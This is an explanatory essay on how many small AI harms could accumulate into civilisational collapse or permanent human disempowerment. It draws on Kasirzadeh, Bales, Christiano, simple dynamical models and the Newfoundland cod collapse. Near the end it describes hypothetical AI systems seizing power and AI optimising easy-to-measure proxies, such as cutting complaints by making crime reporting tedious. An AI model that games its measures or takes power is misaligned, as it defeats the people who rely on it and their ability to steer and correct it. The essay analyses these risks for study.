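# How individually limited AI harms could accumulate into catastrophe

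## What does it mean for small AI harms to add up to a catastrophe?

Accumulative AI risk is the possibility that many harms from artificial intelligence (AI), each small enough for a society to absorb, build up until the society can no longer recover. Most writing on AI and catastrophe is instead about one abrupt event, such as a very capable system escaping human control, that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) compared the two kinds of risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* and named the slow one. Other writers had already described parts of the slow kind, some without considering AI.

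Suppose the electricity companies of some country hand the running of the grid to AI systems over twenty years. The systems make mistakes. One cuts off a district for an hour, another misjudges the next day's demand and costs its owner a few million, and another wears out a transformer early. Each time, the company pays, repairs the damage and carries on. Because the software works well on most days, the companies also cut back. One drops a training drill, another doesn't replace a night shift of engineers who retire, and another removes manual switches that nobody has touched in years. A thousand such episodes go by, and nobody would call any of them a disaster. Then, in the twentieth year, a storm takes down the whole grid, and nobody knows how to restart it by hand, which engineers could have done within days in the first year.

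Each mistake in that story is a bounded harm, meaning its worst case has a limit, so society can absorb it and carry on. Along the way, the companies used up resilience, the capacity of a system to absorb a shock and return to working order. The storm is a triggering event, a disturbance that makes a system fail only because it is already weakened. If the country also has no realistic way of getting its engineers back, it has reached an unrecoverable condition, in which it has lost both something essential and the means of restoring it.

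### Decisive and accumulative risk

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, explained in a 2019 talk that the standard term "existential catastrophe" means an outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential. An existential risk is the risk of such an outcome. Elsewhere, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, he stipulates that a catastrophe is "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events "that is bad in sum". He describes a true existential catastrophe as the decisive moment of human history.

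In what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view, one abrupt, large event by itself ends or permanently cripples civilisation. The usual example is Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. She contrasts this with the accumulative hypothesis, in which less severe disruptions build up over time and together weaken the resilience of society's systems, "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

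The two routes differ in mechanism as well as speed. On the decisive route, a single system causes the initial harm, reaches nearly every part of society and grows stronger with each step. On the accumulative route, many different AI systems each disturb one area, such as a labour market or the supply of news. These disturbances then worsen one another while society becomes less able to correct itself. Kasirzadeh draws this route as a zigzag line because societies partly recover along the way, even as their underlying fragility rises. She does not specify where the critical thresholds lie. Her argument is conceptual and rests on systems analysis and a thought experiment set in 2040, and she calls for simulations to test it.

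It is not obvious how deeply Kasirzadeh and Ord disagree. His stipulation defines how he uses a word and is not evidence that a slow route is impossible. His account of the outcome, the permanent destruction of potential, doesn't require the destruction to be quick. Kasirzadeh also points out that Ord himself describes climate change as a gradual process that aggregates small effects from everyone's choices. She complains that nobody had applied the same idea to existential risk from AI.

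Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023) shows that much depends on how existential catastrophe is defined. One definition it surveys counts an event as an existential catastrophe if the event causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, meaning the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Greaves suggests 90% for "a large fraction" and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

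If each setback in a long series removes 1% of the remaining value, more than half of the original value is gone after 69 setbacks, and more than 90% after 230. Someone who applies the definition to each setback separately will still find no catastrophe.

Another of Greaves's candidates compares two dates instead. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if

E₁ − E₂ > αV

where E₁ and E₂ are the expected values at the earlier and later date, V is the expected value of humanity's future as it stood at the earlier date, and α is the large fraction. By this measure the series of setbacks is a catastrophe, provided the interval is long enough. Greaves puts the definition forward to handle a different puzzle, about losses for which nobody has evidence, so it would be wrong to enlist her as a supporter of the accumulative hypothesis. Still, a definition that looks at an interval has room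 for accumulation, and one that looks only at separate events may not.

### Collapse and quiet loss

Discussions of accumulating harms often fail to distinguish collapse, which happens when a shock hits a weakened system, from permanent loss without a collapse.

The collapse in Kasirzadeh's definition includes a final event. This is consistent with the claim that no single large event does the damage, because the same event would have done much less harm earlier. For example, a storm with a force of 3, in invented units, would cause a bad week in the first year, when the grid's resilience is 10, but would end the system in the twentieth, when its resilience has fallen to 2. If a shock would have destroyed the healthy system too, the case belongs under decisive risk.

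Many conceivable cases fall in between, with a fairly large shock and a fairly weak society, and for those the distinction is a matter of degree. The distinction is also easy to misuse in hindsight, because after any collapse someone can say that the society must have been fragile. That claim is credible only if there is evidence of weakening from before the shock.

The story can also end quietly, without the storm. The lights stay on and the software runs well, but the country can no longer operate its grid any other way, so it has to accept whatever the software does and whatever its suppliers decide. If this loss of choice is permanent and affects something essential, the result is a structural catastrophe, which is an unrecoverable condition in how institutions and systems work rather than the damage done by one event.

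Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment as separate endpoints, alongside extinction. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and the realistic means of regaining it, though people may remain alive and even prosperous. It need not begin with an acute disaster. Extensive delegation to machines could bring it about step by step, a process other writers call gradual disempowerment.

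A loss of this kind might also go unnoticed. In a case that Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship takes over the world and powerful AI makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else rationally keeps hoping for a recovery that cannot come. The case begins with a seizure of power rather than an accumulation of harms, but it shows that a loss can be permanent while the people living through it have good reason to think it isn't. They would have even fewer clues if the loss were slow.

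The two endings require different evidence. Someone arguing that collapse is likely has to show that safety margins are shrinking and that a plausible shock would exceed what remains of them. For quiet loss, the evidence has to show that people are losing the power to reverse an arrangement. The number of outages or accidents doesn't matter in that case, because the grid in the second version of the story might have an excellent safety record.

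### What makes a loss unrecoverable

Sienicki and Sienicki treat even civilisation-scale harm as non-existential if humans survive and can keep or rebuild what a viable civilisation needs, with real control over their affairs. A claim that harm would be unrecoverable therefore needs one argument that the loss would occur and another that no realistic means of restoration would remain.

Ord describes two futures without extinction in which both parts are present. In a "world in ruins", a catastrophe damages the environment so badly that civilisation collapses completely and can never re-establish itself. In a "world in chains", an oppressive totalitarian regime controls the whole world indefinitely, and although the world may have every physical resource it needs to recover, nobody is free to use them.

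Claims about accumulation are most likely to fail on the second part. The country with the dead grid has suffered a grave loss, but it could probably recover by hiring engineers from abroad, calling old ones out of retirement and working from the manuals. It would be unable to recover only if those options were gone too, for instance because every other country had made the same cuts. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that handing decisions to machines does not disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, replacements for the machines and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

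On their account, recovery depends on whether enough capacity remains, or can return, for a viable human future. It does not require a return to how things were, so a society that lost its present institutions and built different ones that worked would have recovered.

People could in principle restore almost any skill or institution, given enough centuries. Recovery is "realistic" only if they could achieve it in the circumstances they would face, with the time, money and authority they would have. There is no agreed standard for judging this, and two people who accept the same facts about a decline may still disagree about whether it is permanent.

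Kasirzadeh considers a related objection, that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity ending or losing its future. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation, so a failure in one region can spread everywhere, and she cites the COVID-19 pandemic. This is a good reason to think a failure could spread widely, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since most of the economies and supply chains that the pandemic disrupted resumed work. A failure that spread everywhere would leave no unharmed neighbours to help with recovery, but showing that it would be unrecoverable also requires an argument for why the damaged societies could not rebuild by themselves.

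### Earlier versions of the idea

In the 1950s, a passenger railway was the only reliable way into Ithaca, New York, in all weather. But it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line did not earn enough to continue, and it shut in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. The Cornell economist Alfred Kahn made this the leading example in his 1966 article on what he called the "tyranny of small decisions", which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes. Each traveller decided only about a single journey, but the railway had to decide whether to keep the whole service based on the sum of those journeys. Kahn wrote that if a hundred consumers choose x, and the market therefore delivers X, it does not follow that the same hundred would have voted for X.

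Nobody in Ithaca was malicious or foolish, yet neither side preferred the outcome. The story illustrates accumulation but not catastrophe, because people could still drive to Ithaca, and somebody with enough money could have reopened the line.

The weakened system enters with Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*. They complain that research on existential risk concentrates on spectacular causes, while historical collapses have often been slow, tangled and, in their word, boring. Borrowing from the study of disasters, they write risk as a product:

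existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness within human systems, and exposure is where the two meet. An earthquake becomes a disaster only where there are buildings it can bring down. The formula has no units, so nobody can calculate with it, but it shows that risk can rise while the hazard stays the same. Liu and colleagues argue that even a minor hazard can tip a vulnerable society towards collapse, and their examples include AI. They suggest that unemployment through automation, automated cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda would not be catastrophes in themselves, but could damage international cooperation so badly that states could no longer deal with other dangers, such as climate change.

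They also identify cases where this way of thinking is of little use. Some hazards are so large that the condition of society hardly matters, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. A rare, enormous event is a different problem from accumulation, even when the average harm is the same. An event with a one in ten thousand chance each year of killing ten million people has an expected toll of a thousand deaths a year, the same as a fault that kills a thousand people every year. A year in which the rare event doesn't happen leaves society as strong as before. The steady fault counts as accumulation here only if each year's deaths also wear down something society needs to cope with the next year, such as its hospitals or its trust in regulators.

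When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts sorted AI risks into misuse, where somebody uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a structural perspective, which asks how a technology changes the circumstances and incentives people face when they make decisions. Their example is the railways of 1914. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation and so helped cause the First World War, even though the trains ran as designed. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

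Their test for a structural risk is whether the danger would remain if one person or organisation behaved differently. If it would, they suggest treating it like an avalanche and asking why the slope became so steep, since what set it off may matter much less. The grid story fits this test well, because the country would have been barely safer if one company had kept its night shift. But structural risks don't have to be accumulative. For example, a single new weapon could upset the balance between nuclear powers almost at once.

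Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, have since applied the word "accumulative" to smaller harms from the daily use of chatbots. They imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the person finds it harder to consider any other view. They offer this as an illustration, not as evidence that it commonly happens, and they do not claim that such harms are as severe as existential threats. Their account is still relevant to how harms could add up to a catastrophe, because they treat accumulation as more than a count of small failures. Personal details that someone shares for separate tasks reveal more once a system combines them, the same replies can have different effects in a different order, and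 a later correction can weaken a harmful pattern.

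## How can limited harms produce an unlimited loss?

Limited harms usually don't accumulate, because people repair the damage from one before the next arrives. A bank refunds a customer whose card its fraud software wrongly blocked. A newspaper corrects a story that relied on a fake picture, and a hospital reschedules the appointments it lost when a system crashed. A society could go through a million such episodes in a century without growing weaker. Anyone who argues that small harms from AI could end in catastrophe therefore has to explain why repair would not keep up.

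It can fail under four conditions. Recovery can slow down. The checks that catch errors can become fewer, worse or too alike. A system can have a threshold, a level of pressure beyond which it changes state abruptly. And one weakened system can speed the decline of another. The simple models below illustrate how each condition works, using invented units. They show that a mechanism is possible, but they are not evidence that any real society works that way.

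### Slower recovery

Suppose that each period, say a year, brings new damage of size h, and that people repair a fraction r of the damage left over from before. If D(t) is the damage in period t, then

D(t+1) = (1 − r) D(t) + h

Damage stops growing once repairs remove as much as new harm adds, which happens at D = h/r. If one unit of harm arrives each year (h = 1) and repairs remove 10% of the accumulated damage each year (r = 0.10), damage settles at 10 units. A system that breaks at 15 units can therefore take one unit of harm every year forever.

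If the repair rate then falls to 0.05, perhaps because experienced staff retire and nobody replaces them, the level at which damage would settle doubles to 20. Starting from 10, damage reaches 12.3 after five periods and passes 15 in the 14th, when the system breaks, even though each harm still has a size of 1 and harms are no more frequent than before.

In this example, the system is doomed once the repair rate r drops below 1/15, or about 0.067, so losing a third of the capacity for repair, rather than half, is enough. If repair stayed the same, the harms would have to grow by half to have the same effect.

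Slower recovery also makes the system easier to break. A system resting at 10 could absorb a sudden extra shock of 4. At the original repair rate, people repair half of that extra damage in about seven periods, but at the lower rate they need about 14, so a second shock is more likely to arrive before they have dealt with the first. By the 13th period of the decline, when damage stands at 14.9, an extra shock of 0.2 would be enough to trigger a breakdown.

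The model's weak point is its assumption that r falls once and then stays constant. In practice, people often repair faster when things get worse, as when a government raises a hospital budget after a scandal, and this stops the decline. But damage can also reduce the capacity for repair, as when an epidemic makes nurses sick. Much of the disagreement about accumulating harms is about which of these effects is stronger.

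### Thinner redundancy

Organisations protect themselves against error by checking important decisions more than once. A loan, a diagnosis or a change to a power grid might have to pass five checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If the checks fail independently, the chance that an error gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

If each of the five checks misses 20% of errors instead of 10%, 32 in 100,000 errors get through all five instead of 1. An inspector who examined any one check would find only a modest decline, from catching 90% of errors to catching 80%. Removing checks does similar harm. If only three of the five remain and each still misses 10%, 100 in 100,000 errors get through.

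More errors get through when the checks tend to miss the same ones. Suppose all five checks rely on the same AI model and so share a blind spot that covers 1% of errors. Each check still misses 10% of errors overall, so testing each check separately would not reveal the problem. But about 1,000 in 100,000 errors now get through all five, a thousand times as many as when the checks were independent. A sixth check with the same blind spot would catch none of these errors.

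An organisation could make its system worse by improving every part of it. Suppose it uses five different checks, each of which misses 10% of errors. If the checks fail independently, about 1 error in 100,000 gets past all five. The organisation then replaces them with five copies of a better model that misses only 5%. If the copies all miss the same errors, five catch no more than one would, and 5,000 in 100,000 get through.

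That is an extreme case, and so is perfect independence. Some errors are hard for anyone to spot, so real checks have always overlapped in what they miss, and 1 in 100,000 would have been too low from the start. The loss from switching to similar machines would then be smaller than the example suggests, and its size depends on how much the new checks overlap compared with the old ones.

### Thresholds and hysteresis

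In the model of slower recovery, damage creeps upwards and the breaking point is simply a number chosen beforehand. In other models the break arises from the workings of the system. The ecologist Robert May analysed such models in 1977, among them one of animals grazing on a pasture. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, used this version of it, for a population that people harvest:

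dx/dt = x(1 − x/10) − c x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the amount of grass, and dx/dt is how fast it changes. The first term is growth, which stops when the grass reaches 10, the most the land can carry. The second is what the animals eat, which increases with the amount of grass, but only up to a limit, c, because they get full. That limit represents the pressure on the pasture.

A grazed pasture can have two stable conditions under the same grazing pressure. When grass is plentiful, the animals are already eating all they can, and growth keeps up with them. When grass is sparse, so little is left to grow that the animals eat the new shoots as they appear. The grass grows back if it is above a tipping level between these two conditions, but dwindles if it falls below that level.

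The equation gives these values as the pressure rises:

| Pressure (c) | Healthy level of grass | Tipping level | Sudden loss needed for collapse | Recovery rate after a small loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | none | none | 0.78 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 0.47 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 0.19 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

The healthy level declines smoothly to about 4.8. Then, at a pressure of about 2.604, it meets the tipping level and both disappear. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* gives this threshold for the model. The only remaining condition is a nearly bare pasture, with grass at about 0.44.

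If a farmer then reduced the pressure to 2.6, the grass would not recover. Even at 2.0, where the pasture used to carry 7.3, it would carry less than 0.7. The grass recovers only when the pressure falls below about 1.79, and then it jumps to 7.7. This is hysteresis, where undoing a change takes a much larger reversal of pressure than the last step that caused it. Here, the pressure must fall by more than 0.8 to undo a collapse whose last step may have been an increase of 0.01.

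The table also shows that the shock needed to cause the collapse gets smaller as the pressure rises. At a pressure of 2.0, a drought would have to destroy 5.3 units of grass at once. At 2.6, a loss of about 0.4 units would be enough, even though the pasture still looks reasonably green.

Recovery from small losses slows as the threshold approaches, with the rate falling from 0.78 to 0.04. Scheffer and colleagues explain that this slowing happens in any continuous model with this type of threshold, and attempts to find early-warning signals are based on it. Slower recovery can therefore be a symptom of a nearby threshold as well as a cause of decline.

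One could apply the model to AI by letting x stand for public trust in a news system and c for the flow of convincing fakes. But the shape of the curve depends on the details. The pasture has two stable conditions because grazing animals get full, and it isn't clear what the equivalent would be in a decline of trust.

### Coupling between systems

The damage model also extends to two systems that depend on each other, such as the press and the courts. A weakened press exposes fewer miscarriages of justice, so fewer are corrected, and weakened courts give reporters less protection. Suppose each system suffers one unit of harm per period and repairs 10% of its damage. Alone, each would settle at 10 units of damage. If each unit of damage in one system also lowered the other's repair rate by 0.2 percentage points, both would settle at about 13.8, still below the breaking point of 15.

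If the reduction is 0.003 instead, they do not settle at any level. Both pass 15 in the 23rd period and keep rising. The harms have not grown in this case either, and neither system had a fault of its own.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis relies heavily on this condition. She treats the economy, politics and the military as linked parts of one global system. In one of her examples, governments extend surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, until democratic institutions are weaker. The loop is plausible, but she doesn't estimate the strength of the links. That omission matters because lowering the strength from 0.003 to 0.002 leaves both systems damaged but standing.

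Links between systems can also help them recover. Healthy courts can protect a struggling press while it recovers, and a rich region can pay for repairs in a poor one. A connected society is more fragile than a divided one only if its links spread more damage than help.

### The collapse of Newfoundland cod

Northern cod live off Newfoundland and Labrador, in eastern Canada, and once supported one of the largest fisheries in the world. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968. No single boat's catch made a noticeable difference. The stock shrank until the late 1970s, recovered somewhat in the 1980s and then fell steeply to its lowest point in 1995. *Increased natural mortality at low abundance can generate an Allee effect* cites an estimated 99% decline between 1962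 and 1992.

In 1992 the Canadian government imposed a fishing moratorium that it intended to last two years (Pedersen, Thompson and colleagues, 2017, *Signatures of the collapse and incipient recovery of an overexploited marine ecosystem*). The moratorium lasted 32 years, though it allowed limited inshore fishing in most of them.

Slower recovery was part of the reason. Since 2004 fishing has killed less than about 5% of the older cod each year, but cod were also dying of other causes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that the rate of these natural deaths stayed below 0.4 before the collapse and peaked at 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At a rate of 0.4, about a third of the fish die within a year, and at 2.5 about nine in ten do. The paper on natural mortality estimates a smaller increase, with the rate doubling in the 1990s and staying high for more than a decade. Its simulations suggest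 that if the death rate rises when a population is small, the population can struggle to recover even without fishing. Scientists still do not fully understand why so many cod died.

Other fish that could have taken over part of the cod's role in the food web had also declined. Pedersen and colleagues examined 33 years of survey catches, covering 30 species that live near the seabed. They found that most of these species collapsed together, and the community lost much of its variety in diet, size and way of life. This is an example of correlated failure in nature, though the survey can't show how much faster cod would have recovered if the other species had not collapsed.

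Coupling is easier to see. Capelin, a small fish that cod eat, collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its former numbers. Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes most natural cod deaths since 2010 to the capelin shortage. The damage also spread to land. Forward (2026) reports in *In cod we trust* that the closure eliminated around 30,000 jobs and that people abandoned entire communities. The fish plant in Port Union had employed about 1,000 people. It reopened as a shrimp plant with 200, and a union leader who grew up in the town told Forward that the community "just never recovered".

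It is harder to say whether the cod crossed a threshold like the one in the grazing model. Hysteresis would produce a sharp fall followed by decades of low numbers under light fishing, as happened here. But the extremely cold water of the early 1990s was also a large outside shock to the fishery, on top of the accumulated catches. And if capelin are scarce, the sea may support fewer cod than it once did, with no second stable condition involved.

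The stock has partly recovered. At the start of 2026 it contained about 542,000 tonnes of fish old enough to spawn, up from 284,000 four years earlier. The Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced that the stock was in the "healthy zone" for the first time since the moratorium, and that the annual quota would rise from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, still well below the 1988 limit of 266,000.

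Oceana Canada's *Moving the Benchmark Won't Rebuild Northern Cod*, a briefing from a conservation group, disputes the label. It points out that the present stock would still be critical under the government's old limit of about 790,000 tonnes. The current limit is about 240,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada defends its method but concedes that revised benchmarks have improved the stock's status by more than the growth in fish alone would justify. *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that the neighbouring cod stock off the south coast is at its lowest level in history and that attempts to rebuild it have failed.

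### Hysteresis is not irreversibility

A system with hysteresis recovers if the pressure on it falls far enough. The recovery can be sudden, as a collapse can, because it can involve the same kind of threshold. For example, fishing for northeast Arctic cod eased after 2007 while the water warmed, and according to *Resilience assessment in complex natural systems*, the stock tipped from a low level to a high one in about 2009.

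Other stocks have fared worse. *Catastrophic dynamics limit Atlantic cod recovery* (Sguotti, Otto and colleagues, 2019) examined 19 collapsed stocks of Atlantic cod and found that two had recovered, six were recovering and 11 remained depleted. Those 11 could still recover, since northern cod would also have looked hopeless for most of the past 30 years.

In the grazing equation, the loss is permanent only when x is exactly zero. The grass can return from 0.44, but at zero both terms of the equation are zero, and reducing grazing cannot bring the grass back because no seed is left. For a society, the equivalent would be losing the last people, records and tools from which it could rebuild something. Unlike grass, though, people might still reinvent what they had lost.

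Loss can also last because nobody can lower the pressure that caused it. The Canadian government could close a fishery with one decision. But if the pressure came from AI systems that thousands of firms and many governments relied on, those firms and governments might all have to act at once to relieve it, and each would have reasons to wait for the others. Society might then never reach the return point, even though one exists.

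Ecologists often use "irreversible" more loosely than the debate about existential risk requires. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, for instance, describes collapses that may be difficult or impossible to reverse "on management-relevant timescales". For a fisherman who was 40 when the moratorium began, 32 years was the rest of his working life, but it is a short interruption to humanity's long-term potential.

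### From ecology to societies

Of the four conditions, thinner redundancy depends least on ecology, because miss rates multiply in the same way for fish, clerks and computer programs. How often an organisation's checks fail, and how often they fail together, remains open, but the organisation could find out by testing them with known errors.

Human systems also provide direct evidence of coupling. The closure in Newfoundland emptied towns. Scheffer and colleagues report that the prices of different stocks move more closely together when a market is falling, and Kasirzadeh notes that the failure of one power station can cascade through an electrical grid. But those financial and electrical failures are fast and stay mostly within one kind of system. The claim that the press, the courts and the labour market weaken one another over decades goes far beyond this evidence.

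There is little social evidence that repeated small harms slow recovery. Port Union shows that a community may fail to recover, but one town's case can't establish that such harms reduce the capacity for repair. Scheffer and colleagues found some evidence in financial markets of the statistical patterns that accompany slowing recovery, but the timing of these patterns was erratic. The idea is still plausible without evidence from ecology, because repair takes staff, money and attention, all of which can run short.

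The argument depends most on the analogy in the case of thresholds with hysteresis. Experiments have demonstrated two stable states in lakes, where researchers can change the pressure and observe the result. *Tipping point realized in cod fishery* argues that cod in the western Baltic crossed a threshold, but acknowledges that field data alone can rarely prove that alternative stable states exist. The paper on methods for detecting early warnings used simulated data partly because, for most real series with an abrupt change, there was no clear evidence that the change was of this type.

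Sguotti and colleagues fitted a model with a built-in fold to data from 19 fish stocks. They judged the fit valid for 16 and found that the model generally described the data better than models without a fold. They concluded that warming water had made the response to fishing discontinuous for most stocks. For northern cod, however, the estimated effect of temperature was not statistically significant. They also caution that a statistical model cannot reveal the biological process behind the pattern, and researchers cannot run a controlled experiment on a whole ocean to identify it.

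There is less evidence about thresholds in societies. Markets are the only social system for which Scheffer and colleagues review data in their 2009 paper. *Anticipating Critical Transitions*, a later review by Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, mentions escape from a poverty trap as a critical transition, so crossing a threshold can be beneficial. Abrupt social changes are common, but a sudden, large cause may produce one without any threshold.

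Catastrophe theory, the branch of mathematics that classifies such jumps, became a fad in the 1970s, and people applied it to almost every science. Critics attacked many of the applications as misuse, and Sguotti and colleagues recount that most researchers then dismissed the theory until the 2000s. The mathematics was sound, but its users lacked evidence that the equations described what they were studying.

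The accumulative hypothesis could still be true without thresholds of this kind. In the model of slower recovery, a fixed breaking point and a falling repair rate are enough to cause a collapse, and two coupled systems can decline together even if the curve has no fold. Without hysteresis, though, a society that noticed the decline could reverse it by easing the pressure a little, so the argument that the loss would last would need other support.

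Unlike grass and cod, people also form expectations about the system they live in. Traders who discover a pattern in prices make money from it until it disappears, and a government that expects a shortage of engineers can train more. But expectations can also make matters worse. In a bank run, depositors who fear a collapse cause it by withdrawing their money.

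## Which scenarios have been proposed, and how do they run?

Slower repair, weaker checks, thresholds and coupling can undermine any society, with or without AI, but several writers have described how AI could bring these conditions about. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a shock brings down a weakened civilisation. In others, society does not collapse, but people permanently lose their influence over the economy and the state.

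These writers argue that their scenarios are plausible enough to take seriously, not that they are likely. Detail helps readers find the weak points in a scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario more probable, because each added event also has to happen.

### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh divides the path to catastrophe into four stages. It begins with a perturbation, which can be as small as a software bug in one AI model. The effect then spreads to connected systems, such as those that rely on the model's output. Next it grows, because failures overload neighbouring parts or feedback loops amplify errors. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly.

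Her thought experiment, "the perfect storm MISTER", is named after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. It is set in 2040, when AI assistants help run cities, companies and homes, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online.

In one proposed scenario, propagandists use AI to tailor fake evidence to each person, and people who have been fooled become easier to fool again. Criminals break into household devices, first to steal identities and later to attack power grids with networks of them. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Democracies adopt mass surveillance, so people censor themselves, and automated profiling discriminates against some of them. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70%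 of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a China-centred one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse, and people riot. After years of faked news, people don't trust one another or the authorities, so order takes longer to restore. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more mistakes as conditions become more volatile. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with recovery extremely difficult and irreversible collapse a real possibility.

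Few of the harms in this story stay small. A hacked refrigerator does limited harm, but the loss of two jobs in five is a disaster in itself, and a terrorist's new pathogen could be one too. The story therefore does little to support the idea that harms a society barely notices could gradually endanger it. It better supports the claim that several serious crises are more dangerous together than separately.

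Kasirzadeh writes that "a modest perturbation" could set off the cascade in a fragile society, but the trigger in her scenario is an attack that blacks out three continents, which would be among the worst events in modern history. She presents this attack as the culmination of years of escalating ones, so the accumulation helps explain why it happens. But this doesn't show that the earlier weakening of society is what makes the attack fatal.

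As with the storm and the electricity grid, the weakening matters only if the world of 2025 would have recovered from the same attack. The evidence that it matters would be even stronger if a much smaller attack, such as one that blacked out a single country, were enough to bring down the world of 2040. Kasirzadeh describes only a huge attack on a weak world, so her thought experiment can't separate the effect of the weakness from the effect of the attack.

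One of the two objections she answers is that past civilisations have collapsed without permanent loss. As discussed earlier, she replies that a modern collapse would spread everywhere. The perfect storm scenario gives little further reason to think the loss would be permanent. Engineers can rebuild power grids, and the survivors would still have books and tools. The most likely source of permanent damage in the scenario is the wars at the end, but a large enough nuclear war would be a danger whatever came before it. Her reply better supports a more modest thesis she also mentions, that accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe short of an existential one.

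The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many disruptions, so the model is of little use for assessing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is an advantage, because it matches the real world better than the paperclip story does and can guide monitoring. She is right that a danger can be real and still be hard to predict. But she doesn't yet specify which observations would show that the danger is growing, or that there is none, and this limits the model's usefulness even if it is realistic.

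### Harms that weaken the response to other harms

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) that AI could cause several distinct harms, that these would interact, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. His central claim is that crises occurring together do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. If disinformation alone would do 3 units of harm and unemployment alone 4, then on his view both at once would do far more than 7.

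Bales starts from a world without the usual ingredients of an AI takeover. No single actor dominates, change is slow enough for people to follow, and no AI system has an insatiable goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. The harms interact because some reduce society's capacity to deal with the rest, and he describes four ways this could happen.

- Inequality can set off a struggle for elite positions. People who fail to get one can lead a resentful public against the government, which then becomes less able to govern.
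- Frequent attacks and accidents use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals.
- Rich people can shelter in private hospitals and gated communities, so many of those with the power to act have little reason to.
- Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

In the damage model from the previous section, each of these would lower the repair rate. Bales is more specific than Kasirzadeh about why recovery would slow down, though he doesn't estimate by how much. Because he deliberately leaves out effects that would reduce the risk, such as AI that strengthens cyber defence or a dramatic accident that leads to careful regulation, his argument shows where trouble could arise but not how likely it is. He compares this approach to NASA studying how a space mission could fail without claiming that it will.

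Bales sees three main routes from there to a permanent loss. A few people, companies or countries with the best AI could gain so much power that nobody can dislodge them. People could hand most decisions to competing AI systems and then be unable to take them back. Or AI systems could seize power deliberately, which would be easier in a divided society that had already given them much of its power. Deliberate seizure is the standard example of decisive risk, but on this route slow damage may make the sudden takeover possible.

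In each of these routes, the loss lasts because somebody or some system holds on to power, not because society is too damaged to rebuild. Bales mentions only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war, the possibility closest to Kasirzadeh's ending.

### Pursuing what is easy to measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already described how people might permanently hand over decisions. He assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, the problem of making an AI system try to do what its users want, and outlines two scenarios that could follow.

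The first scenario starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error is much less useful to someone who wants Bob to work out whether he should vote for Alice, because there is no quick way to score the result. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it helps the campaigner more.

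Institutions would therefore give AI systems measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit in place of value to customers, or fewer complaints in place of less crime. Suppose a city has 100 burglaries a month and victims report half of them, so the police receive 50 complaints. If the police prevent 20 burglaries, complaints fall to 40. If they instead make reporting so tedious that only 30% of victims bother, complaints fall to 30, but there are still 100 burglaries. A system that searches for the largest fall in complaints will choose to make reporting tedious.

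People can correct this for a while by noticing the trick and choosing a better measure. Christiano expects the correction to become too complicated for human reasoning, so that people have to automate it too, again with some measurable goal. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people really are getting richer. A state that stops using the systems falls behind economically and militarily. In the end, people have no real ability to influence where their society is going, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper".

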